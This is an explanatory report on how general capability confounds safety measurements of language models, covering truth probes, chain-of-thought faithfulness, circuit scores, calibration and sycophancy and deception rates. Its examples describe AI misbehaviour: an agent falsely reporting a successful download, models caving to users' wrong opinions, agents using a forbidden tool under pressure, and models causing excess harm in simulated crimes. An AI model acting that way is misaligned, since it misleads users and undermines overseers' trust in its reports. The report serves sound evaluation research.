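# Separating internal-structure measurements from general capability when comparing the safety of AI models

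## What the measurements are and how general ability enters them

Researchers compare the safety of language models partly by scores that describe a model's inner workings or its behavior. Some of these scores are based on the model's internal states, some on the reasoning it writes before answering, and some on how often it deceives or flatters users. Many of them rise or fall with the model's general ability. A difference between two models on such a score may therefore reflect a difference in general ability rather than in the property the score is meant to measure, and researchers are increasingly trying to separate the two.

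In a hypothetical comparison, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states distinguishes true statements from false ones 90% of the time for model A and 75% for model B. When a user states a wrong opinion, model A abandons a correct answer in 10% of cases and model B in 30%. Model A also scores higher on every general test of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, so it is unclear what the other differences show about safety.

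The two scores may tell us a good deal about the models' safety, but they could come out this way even if the models differed only in how much they know. Model A knows more facts, so the classifier has more to find. Model A is also unsure less often, so it has less reason to defer to the user. *Check My Work?* (2025), a test in which a simulated student suggests answers, likewise found that more capable models were less prone to give in. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used a different test of deference to the user and found that more capable chat models gave in more, so nobody can assume even the direction of the effect in advance.

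Capability here means a model's general ability across many tasks. It can't be observed directly, so researchers estimate it from test scores, training compute (the amount of arithmetic that went into training) or a similar proxy. Task accuracy is narrower: the share of items a model answers correctly on one particular test. A more capable model can have lower accuracy on a given task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside networks, reports task accuracies for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and Llama-3.1 8B, which is nearly seventy times larger. One task is to finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of such sentences right and Llama gets 71%. On addition with numbers of up to two digits, GPT-2 Small gets 0% and Llama gets 96%. A capability control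 is a measured quantity that researchers hold fixed or adjust for when comparing models. Anyone who used accuracy on the name task as that control would wrongly rank GPT-2 Small as more capable than Llama.

### Four families of measurement

Internal-structure measurements, such as probe accuracy, chain-of-thought faithfulness and circuit strength, are scores meant to describe how a model computes its outputs, not how good those outputs are. Deception and sycophancy rates measure behaviour instead, but general capability confounds them too. Measuring a deception rate also requires a claim about what the model believes.

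A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from them. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs many true and false sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru", through the model and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits the classifier to the true and false labels and tests it on new sentences. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) did this for deception in *Caught in the Act*. They had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then fitted a simple linear classifier to the activations at the end of each argument.

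Accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so researchers often report AUROC instead. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a truth probe scores two true statements 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

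Faithfulness scores measure how well a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, reflects what produced that answer. One kind of test, which *Lie to Me* (2026) describes in its survey of the field, plants a hint in the question. If a note that "a professor thinks it's C" switches the model's answer to C and the written reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning was unfaithful. Another kind edits the reasoning, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checks whether the answer changes. A simpler score counts how often the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, on the assumption that reasoning which never changes the answer plays no part in producing it. These tests can give different results on the same data.

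*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether a wrong final answer alone could distinguish reasoning that human annotators had marked as unfaithful from reasoning they had marked as faithful. This clue reached an AUROC of 0.696, because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with a wrong answer. It matched or beat every purpose-built metric tested, and only a language model prompted to act as judge did better.

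A circuit is a subset of a model's components that, researchers claim, carries out a given behaviour. In the sentence about Mary and John, the behaviour is preferring "Mary" to "John" as the next word. To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on the sentence but overwrite every component outside the circuit with the value it takes on an altered sentence, and see how much of the preference survives. Circuit faithfulness is the surviving share. (It has little in common with chain-of-thought faithfulness apart from the word.) With $m$ for the margin by which the model favours one answer over its rival, $\mathcal{C}$ for the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ for the full network and $\varnothing$ for the network with every component overwritten,

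$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full network has a margin of 4, the overwritten network 0 and the circuit 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

Behavioural rates can be measured without access to the model's internals. The sycophancy rate is how often a model adopts a user's stated view without new evidence. For example, a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user says "I think it's Sydney", and the model agrees. The deception rate is how often a model asserts something it does not believe, under a stated test of belief. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tells the user a download succeeded after its software tool reports that the file does not exist. These rates are meant to measure propensity, a tendency to act in a certain way, which *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren,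 Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from capability. Models with similar capability can differ widely in propensity. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out their steps without failure at similar rates (85.2% and 84.2%), but Haiku did more harm than the task required in 18.3% of cases and Sonnet in 5.0%.

To see whether one of these scores moves with capability, researchers rank a panel of models by capability and again by the safety score, then compute the rank correlation between the two lists. A value of 1 means the order is the same, -1 means it is reversed, and a value near 0 means the two orders are largely unrelated. Ren and colleagues cite, for comparison, a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams built to measure much the same thing. Several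 of the safety benchmarks in their survey correlate with capability about as strongly. But a correlation doesn't explain why the two lists agree, and what a researcher should do about it depends on the reason.

### Four routes from ability to score

General ability sometimes enters a measurement through its scoring rule, which this report calls the scoring route. AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives AI agents harmful multi-step jobs, grades how much of each job the agent completes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that an agent that attempts the harmful job and fails then counts as safe, just like one that refuses. Incompetence can also make a model look less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained some small models so heavily on multiple-choice questions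 that they answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automatic judge rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

The circuit ratio has a subtler version of the problem, caused by its denominator. If a circuit falls short of the full model's effect by 0.5 and the full effect is 5, faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 0.9. If the full effect is 0.25, the same shortfall gives -0.25/0.25, or -1, which looks like a severe failure. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extremely poor scores on individual prompts often come from a small denominator rather than a defect in the circuit. They studied variation between prompts, but a weaker model, with small effects on many prompts, would presumably get more of these scores. The remedy for the scoring route is to change the score, for example by counting refusals separately from failures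 or reporting the ratio's numerator and denominator side by side.

General ability can enter through knowledge, even when the scoring rule is sound, if the test requires knowledge that the weaker model lacks. A sycophancy test, for example, is meant to detect a model abandoning its belief under pushback, which can't happen if the model had no belief to begin with. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question repeatedly to see how settled their answers were, and then pushed back. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the user's suggestion 7.0% of the time when its answers had all agreed and 77.2% of the time when they had not. A raw sycophancy rate combines both cases, so a model that is more often unsure looks more sycophantic. Circuit measurements also depend on knowledge, since there is little point in looking for the addition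 circuit of a model that gets no additions right.

A test can avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy or lying by covering only what each model knows, or by supplying the facts. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) applies a similar filter, keeping items on which the model strongly and repeatedly favours the right answer. Xu and colleagues put the relevant facts into the prompt, which removes most ignorance. But filtering can bias a comparison between models, because each model ends up with its own set of questions and the stronger model's set will usually contain harder ones. Simply not counting ignorance as lying can also bias the comparison. On the MASK benchmark, an item on which a model shows no consistent belief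 is not counted as a lie but stays in the total, so a model with fewer consistent beliefs has fewer chances to lie.

The causal route differs because ability actually helps produce the behaviour. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) says strategic deception requires awareness of one's situation, the pursuit of goals, and a grasp of what others believe. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, calls such abilities capability preconditions. A model without them will have a low rate of strategic deception because it lacks the ability, not necessarily because it is safer. Having the ability to deceive also doesn't show that a model is inclined to do so. Newer models do much better than older ones on tests that ask them to mislead someone, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that those tests supply the deceptive goal in the prompt. Success on them is evidence of skill,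 but doesn't show whether a model would form such a goal unprompted.

In this case, unlike in the others, subtracting whatever capability predicts would be a mistake if the question is how dangerous a model is. If model A deceives more than model B because it is able to plan a deception, it still deceives more, and anyone deciding whether to release it needs to know that. Subtracting the effect of capability answers a different question, which is whether model A deceives more than one would expect of a model this able. Both questions are reasonable, and researchers have to say which one they are asking. In practice, they can measure ability and propensity separately, as *VirtualCrime* does, and report both.

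In the final route, the shared-cause route, a third factor raises both capability and the safety score without either affecting the other. Newer training is an obvious candidate, because a developer's latest model typically has more data, more compute and a more refined final stage of training than its predecessor. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that an older GPT-3 model failed at deception even in simple scenarios where GPT-4 succeeded, and that it remains unclear whether size, memorised data or newer training methods explain the difference. If size explains it, the case looks like the causal route, but if the training method does, a larger model trained the old way might do no better.

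There is some evidence that training matters independently of capability. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of twelve models in which training method predicted chain-of-thought faithfulness better than size did. It also cites an experiment in which a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores on two knowledge tests still differed in safety between developers. The best remedy is to hold the training recipe fixed, either by comparing sizes within one model family or by training models for the purpose. Partial correlation removes the part of each score that capability predicts, so it removes the recipe's influence only to the extent that the recipe correlates with capability. Matching released models on capability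 has the same weakness.

A score can have several causes at once. Model A may have resisted the user's wrong opinions both because it knew more of the answers and because its developer had trained it against flattery. A knowledge filter would control for the first cause but not the second.

### Comparing methods and comparing models

Much research on these measurements compares methods on a single model, such as two probes on the same activations or two ways of finding a circuit in the same network. The model's competence is then constant, so it can't cause a difference in score. But when someone uses a score that worked well in this setting to rank models, competence varies between them and can affect the result.

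Ren and colleagues have an unusually clean example. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true; lower is better. Write $c$ for the model's confidence in an answer and $a(c)$ for the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The score then splits into two parts:

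$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(a(c)-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Suppose one model is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, so their Brier scores equal the refinement term, which is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. The second model's score is about five times worse, entirely because it is less accurate. Accuracy barely changes between two calibration techniques on a single model, so the Brier score may work well for comparing them. Across chat models, the correlation between good Brier scores and accuracy was 0.955. For the square root of the calibration term alone, it was 0.201.

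Circuit scores have a similar restriction. Mueller and colleagues built their summary metrics to rank methods of finding circuits, so a higher score for one network than another is weak evidence that the first has the stronger circuit. Researchers don't reliably follow such restrictions. Ren and colleagues describe how early work on the robustness of image classifiers used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

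Studying a single model doesn't always hold capability constant either. Applying a new probe leaves the model unchanged, but further training changes it, as the models that answered in single letters show. A comparison before and after training therefore needs a capability control, as a comparison of two different models does. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) turns this into a check on the safety score itself by giving one model different personalities and seeing whether its safety score changes while its score on a general knowledge test stays the same. If so, the safety score probably measures more than capability. This is useful to know, but it doesn't establish what caused the gap between model A and model B, since they also differ in capability.

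## Surveys that correlate safety scores with capability

The simplest way to find out whether a safety score varies with capability is to score many models on both and correlate the results. Ren and colleagues did this in 2024 with 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The strongest chat model was Mixtral 8x22B, so their results apply to open-weight models of early 2024. Later researchers have reused their data and their question, and have reached conflicting conclusions.

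### Building the capability score

The method starts from a table with one row per model and one column per capability test. Ren and colleagues used twelve tests, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical questions). They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that a test with widely spread scores couldn't dominate the others.

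They then took the first principal component of the table, which is the weighting of the tests that spreads the models out the most. If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is that test's weight, with the squared weights summing to 1, the capability score is

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\, z_{ij}$$

With only two positively correlated tests, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first test and half a standard deviation above on the second would score 0.71 × (1 + 0.5), or about 1.06. With twelve tests, those that correlate most strongly with the others get the most weight. The chat models' scores ranged from -7.56 (Qwen-1.5 0.5B) to 4.85 (Mixtral 8x22B), and these scores are comparable only within this group of models.

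The component captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. These percentages mostly reflect how well the tests agree. If twelve tests all correlated with one another at $r$, the first component would capture $(1+11r)/12$ of the variance. The mean correlation between the capability tests was 0.675 for chat models, which gives 70.2%. The score also represents some abilities better than others. The MATH test of competition problems correlated with it at only 0.615, compared with 0.897 for MedQA, so a safety test that depended on advanced mathematics could look less tied to capability than it is.

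Finally, Ren and colleagues reversed safety scores where needed so that higher always means safer, then computed each score's rank correlation with the capability score. For the 21 chat models whose training compute they could estimate, they also computed each safety score's rank correlation with compute. The table shows some of their results.

| Test | What a higher score means | Capability, chat models | Capability, base models | Compute, chat models |
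|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 | 0.703 | 0.816 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.697 | 0.831 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts built to extract harmful answers | -0.314 | -0.792 | -0.152 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotyped guesses | -0.373 | 0.308 | -0.175 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Acts less harmfully in text adventure games | -0.499 | -0.483 | -0.316 |
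| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | -0.668 | -0.656 | -0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | -0.875 | -0.925 | -0.911 |

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both machine ethics benchmarks, but their correlations with capability have opposite signs. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, which more capable models have more of, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, since a propensity test could still track capability. For example, more capable models tend to do worse on the sycophancy test.

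To decide what counts as a strong correlation, they use the 0.815 correlation between SAT and ACT mathematics scores and their own average of 0.675 between capability tests. A safety test that correlates with capability about as strongly as capability tests do with each other is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They treat anything below 0.40 as low but don't derive that threshold, though it is about two standard deviations below the 0.675 average.

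"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" applies its cut-off to the signed correlation, so it also describes the results for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low. This makes sense for the paper's main concern, safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A score that gets worse as models become more capable can't be used that way. But for someone comparing two models, a correlation of -0.668 is as much of a problem as one of 0.668, because in either case a gap between the models' scores may come from capability.

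The cut-off is also more precise than the data can support. With 26 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.69, and these models weren't independent, since eight of them belong to the Qwen-1.5 family. The difference between ETHICS and sycophancy is far too large for this uncertainty to matter, but the difference between a correlation of 0.35 and one of 0.45 means little.

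### Why the Brier score tracks accuracy

Calibration is the one case in the survey where algebra explains the correlation. The Brier score tracks accuracy because it contains a refinement term as well as calibration error, and this split takes a few lines to derive. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence $c$, and let $a$ be the share of them that are right. A right answer costs $(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one costs $c^2$, so the average cost is

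$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = c^2 - 2ac + a = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

Averaging over all confidence levels gives the two terms. The square root of the first term is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which had a correlation of only 0.201 with accuracy.

There is a wrinkle, because $a(1-a)$ is largest at one half. On a four-option test, a calibrated model that improved from 25% to 50% accuracy would see this term get worse. The score that Ren and colleagues computed avoids the problem by averaging the squared error over all the options, including those the model didn't choose. The same algebra then applies to each option. If $q_k$ is how often option $k$ is right when the model states a given set of probabilities, the refinement term for $K$ options is the average of

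$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(1-q_k)$$

A calibrated model that guesses evenly among four options has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, averaged over the options. The score falls to 0.167 if the model gives its favourite option 50% and splits the rest evenly, and to 0.024 if the favourite gets 95%. So a calibrated model's Brier score improves as it learns more answers, even though its calibration hasn't changed.

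If this explanation is right, reducing calibration error should tie the Brier score even more closely to accuracy, since refinement will make up more of what is left. Ren and colleagues tried temperature tuning, which rescales a model's confidence without changing its preferred answer. On MMLU the Brier score's correlation with accuracy rose from 0.955 to 0.999, and on MedQA from 0.834 to 0.967. (On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it was 0.992 both before and after.)

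The RMS calibration error is a better choice for comparing models, but it can still correlate with accuracy. On PIQA, the correlation before tuning was 0.479, above the 0.40 cut-off. This figure uses accuracy on PIQA rather than the general capability score, so it isn't strictly comparable with those in the table.

### What a raw correlation records

Most safety scores have no such decomposition, so the correlation is the only evidence available. A common objection is that the correlation depends more on the models in the panel than on the test. Even a perfect test of safety could correlate with capability through a shared cause, if newer, more capable models also receive more safety training. WMDP's strongly negative correlation would weaken, and might change sign, if developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their most capable models, even if the questions stayed the same. Someone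 could also lower the correlation for a favoured test by choosing which models to include.

The survey's appendix supports this objection. On the human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was -0.792 among base models and only -0.314 among chat models. The attacks were the same, but chat models have had training that base models lack. Perhaps the more capable base models wrote more competent harmful answers, and refusal training then weakened the correlation. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation changed sign, from 0.308 to -0.373. Ren and colleagues write that their analysis generally doesn't change markedly with base models. That is true of sycophancy and roughly true of ETHICS and TruthfulQA, but not of the human-written jailbreaks or the ambiguous BBQ questions.

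They answer the objection by limiting what they use the correlations for. They recommend measuring the correlations again as developers adopt new training methods, and they use them mainly to ask which safety problems will persist as the current mainstream class of models scales up. The correlations reflect past training, but that doesn't matter for this purpose as long as the next models are trained in much the same way. A problem that has shrunk with each larger model will then probably keep shrinking, whatever the mechanism.

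This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it doesn't support the stronger claim, which Ren and colleagues also make, that a highly correlated benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". The same correlation would appear if the more capable models had also received better safety training. The algebra of the Brier score rules out that explanation. For ETHICS, the content of the questions makes the stronger claim plausible, but the correlation alone can't establish it.

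### Why a low correlation does not validate a test

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't necessarily indicate a benchmark's quality. A test that scored models by tossing coins would, on average, have no correlation with capability. Some tests also barely separate the models. Most models scored close to 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, and MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models. When real differences are small, noise has more influence on the ranking and pulls correlations towards zero.

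A better check is whether tests of the same property agree with one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) runs a small version of this check on data from Ren and colleagues, for tests without a high positive correlation with capability. Many of these tests barely correlated with each other, but three jailbreak tests clearly agreed, which is some evidence that they measure a real property. The lack of agreement among the other tests is harder to interpret, because there is no particular reason to expect, for example, that a well-calibrated model would also resist flattery.

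Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this check on a much larger scale, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, dropped eight that failed quality checks, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Capability benchmarks for the same concept consistently agreed, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Many pairs of benchmarks within refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind.

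In one of their examples, a BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Across the panel, BBQ accuracy was more strongly related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

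The way a test is scored can also affect how it correlates with other tests. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues asked what predicts whether two benchmarks rank models alike. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, shared concept no longer predicted agreement. So a safety test might correlate weakly with capability partly because a language model grades it while the capability tests use fixed answers, which would not be evidence about safety.

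Desai and colleagues note that low agreement doesn't prove the safety tests are bad. Bias may consist of several things that needn't occur together. If so, a single low correlation with capability is even weaker evidence of which one a test measures.

### Three later surveys and their disagreement

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that capability and safety are largely decoupled. The researchers gave AI agents tasks with two tools, one safe and one forbidden, and told each agent that both would do the job but that using the forbidden one would have serious consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent then received up to twelve increasingly insistent messages about, for example, deadlines or lost revenue. The score was the share of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool, and it ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0%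 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The forbidden tool always works and needs no inputs, so the design prevents weak agents from looking safe just because they fail at a harmful job. It may instead make them look slightly less safe, because an agent has to gather information before it can call the safe tool. The correlation between safety and Arena Elo, a rating based on which of two anonymous models' answers people prefer, was about 0.10. With only twelve models, the 95% interval runs from about -0.50 to 0.64, so the result is compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one in either direction.

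By contrast, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LPS-BENCH*, found that more capable models were safer. They ran 13 models through 570 simulated computer tasks, some with vague but innocent requests and some with a malicious user, and counted a run as safe only if every step met the task's criteria. They plotted the results against instruction-following ability and reported a positive association, but gave no coefficient. On the malicious tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was safe 95.8% of the time, while all six open-weight models were below 6%.

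Part of this association probably comes from how safety is defined. On a malicious task, an agent passes only if it sees through the disguise and then refuses or stops in time, which takes skill. One of the nine risk categories is inefficient planning, such as failing to run steps in parallel, which most people would call a lack of competence. Training probably explains another part. GPT-5 was safe on 31.4% of malicious tasks and GPT-5.1 on 82.2%. Llama 3.1 70B was safe on only 5.1%, compared with 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, despite being nearly nine times as large. Chen and colleagues list safety tuning among the likely causes.

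In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models from 1 to 5 on several dimensions of their advice to people whose circumstances limit what they can do, such as a stateless person who can't safely go to the police. The "Capability" score uses the word in the economist Amartya Sen's sense and measures whether the user could carry out the advice. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, this feasibility score rose by 0.71, while the score for avoiding harm fell by 0.09. Among the Gemini models, gains of about 0.6 in feasibility came with gains of 0.05 to 0.11 in harm avoidance. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety doesn't follow capability.

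Across the full panel of 15 models, the rank correlation between overall score, which leaves out harm, and harm avoidance is about 0.87. Among the eight models with the highest overall scores, it is about 0.14. The weak models score poorly on everything, including harm avoidance, and they produce nearly all of the correlation. The gap between the two figures shows how much a result can depend on whether the panel includes weak models. Neither figure is a correlation with general capability, since the overall score comes from the same test and the same automatic judge as the harm avoidance score.

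### Definitions, panels and proxies

These surveys differ in how they define safety, which models they include and how they measure capability, so we can't tell from their headline results which difference matters most. The data from Ren and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because we can change one of the three while holding the others nearly fixed.

Changing the definition of the safety score has the largest effect on its correlation with capability. For the same chat models and the same capability score, the correlation was -0.373 on BBQ's ambiguous questions and 0.768 on the questions whose text supplies the answer. On TruthfulQA, changing only the scoring also changed the correlation. When models wrote their own answers, it was 0.328 if the score counted only truthfulness and 0.729 if the answers also had to be informative. A model that answers "I have no comment" does well on the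 first score but badly on the second.

The correlation between safety scores and capability also depends on which models are surveyed. Moving from base to chat models shifted it by 0.68 on the ambiguous BBQ questions and by 0.48 on the human-written jailbreaks. Correlations are also less stable in small panels. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of agent-safety tests, a correlation of -0.64 between two safety scores disappeared as the panel grew from seven models to eighteen.

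Replacing the capability score with training compute made less difference. Among the tests for which the survey's main text gives both figures, the largest shift was 0.26, on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes. Some of that shift may come from the five chat models without compute estimates. The small differences are unsurprising, because compute and the capability score have a correlation of 0.965 among base models. Ren and colleagues found that Arena ratings correlated less closely with their capability score, at 0.621, and classed them as an alignment benchmark, while Sehwag and colleagues used the ratings to measure capability.

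PropensityBench and LPS-Bench also have five models in common. Claude Sonnet 4 is the safest of the five on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the least safe on PropensityBench, behind Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but second safest on LPS-Bench. The models are the same and the order doesn't depend on any capability proxy, so this reversal must come from the tests. Five models are too few to settle the matter, but the reversal fits the larger pattern, in which much of the disagreement over whether capable models are safer probably comes from different definitions of "safe".

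## Choosing a capability control and what adjustment can identify

In the survey by Ren and colleagues, replacing the capability score with training compute made little difference to most of the raw correlations. A noisy capability measure usually just weakens such correlations, but it causes a more serious problem when a researcher uses it to adjust for capability. The adjustment then removes only part of the difference in capability, and the rest can look like a difference in safety.

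### Partial correlation and measurement error

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models with more accurate truth probes are also more honest. Across a panel of models, the probe score $X$ and the honesty score $Y$ correlate at 0.60, but both also rise with capability, $Z$. The researcher fits one line that predicts the probe score from capability and another that predicts honesty from capability. Each model then has two residuals, the amounts by which it beats or misses those predictions, and the partial correlation is the correlation between them. A formula gives the same number without the lines:

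$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}$ is the correlation that capability alone would produce between the two scores. If the probe score correlates with true capability at 0.80 and the honesty score does at 0.70, the product is 0.56. Subtracting this from the original correlation of 0.60 leaves 0.04, and dividing by the denominator gives 0.09, so capability accounts for almost all of the original correlation. Wang and colleagues used a rank version of this method in their audit of agent-safety tests. It converts all the scores to ranks before fitting the lines, so it depends less on the scale of each test.

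In practice, researchers have only a proxy for capability, such as a test score. The proxy's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true capability; the rest is noise. At a reliability of 0.7, its correlations with the other scores shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.84. The 0.80 becomes 0.67, the 0.70 becomes 0.59, and their product falls from 0.56 to 0.39. The partial correlation is now 0.35, about halfway between the raw 0.60 and the true 0.09, because the proxy adjusts for only part of capability.

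Adding models makes this false finding seem more certain. With 20 models, the 95% interval around 0.35 is about -0.13 to 0.69. With 40, it is 0.03 to 0.60, which excludes zero. With 100, it is 0.16 to 0.51, which also excludes the true value.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this problem with a simulation of 120 summer days in which ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths correlate at 0.49 because both rise in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature brings the correlation to -0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves it at 0.33, so ice cream would wrongly appear dangerous even on equally hot days. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, this false result appeared 92% of the time.

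Their error rates are lower for small samples. With 30 cases, correlations of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8, a test designed to give 5% false positives gives 7%, and at a reliability of 0.4 it gives 12%. With 30,000 cases and correlations of only 0.2, the rates at those two reliabilities are 25% and 76%. Most panels of language models have a few dozen members, too few to detect most effects, so the false positive rate will rarely be badly inflated. The estimate is still biased, though, and anyone who quotes it without its interval will repeat the bias.

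Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that include measurement error explicitly. A researcher with several capability tests can estimate reliability from how well they agree. With only one, the researcher has to assume a value, and they advise repeating the analysis over a range of values. If $R$ is the assumed reliability and $r_{XZ}$ and $r_{YZ}$ are now the correlations with the proxy, the corrected partial correlation is

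$$\frac{R\,r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(R-r_{XZ}^2)(R-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

For the example above, it gives these values:

| Assumed reliability of the capability proxy | Partial correlation of probe score and honesty |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | -0.16 |

The sign changes between 0.7 and 0.6. A researcher who can't rule out either value can't say whether better probes go with more honesty or less at equal capability.

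### What each control leaves out

Training compute has a clear advantage as a capability control because it doesn't depend on test results, so it can't share a test's quirks with the safety score. Ren and colleagues used published compute figures where they could and otherwise estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or word fragments). By this formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. Developers of closed models often publish neither the parameter count nor the token count. A comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute data are much scarcer for these models, especially recent ones.

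A measure of compute also leaves out how well a developer used it. Better data, better algorithms and further training after the main run can all make a model more capable with little or no extra compute, and some models improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capability of many models from their test scores. It puts o1-mini, on its high reasoning setting, at 2.16 and GPT-4.5, a much larger model, at 2.09.

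Sometimes, though, compute is a better guide to general capability than benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied what happens when developers use knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, which they don't regard as cheating because it needn't involve the test questions themselves. At equal compute, newer models outscored older ones on MMLU's exam questions. But a plot on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows old and new models following the same trend once the researchers adjusted for this preparation. The newer models' higher scores came largely from preparation for that kind of test, so MMLU would have overstated their general ability.

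Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, usually averaged per token. It varies smoothly and works even for models too weak to answer exam questions. But per-token loss isn't comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently, so researchers should compare total loss on the same text. If one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, its total loss is 2,000. If another splits the same passage into 800 tokens with an average loss of 2.4, its total is 1,920, so it predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token.

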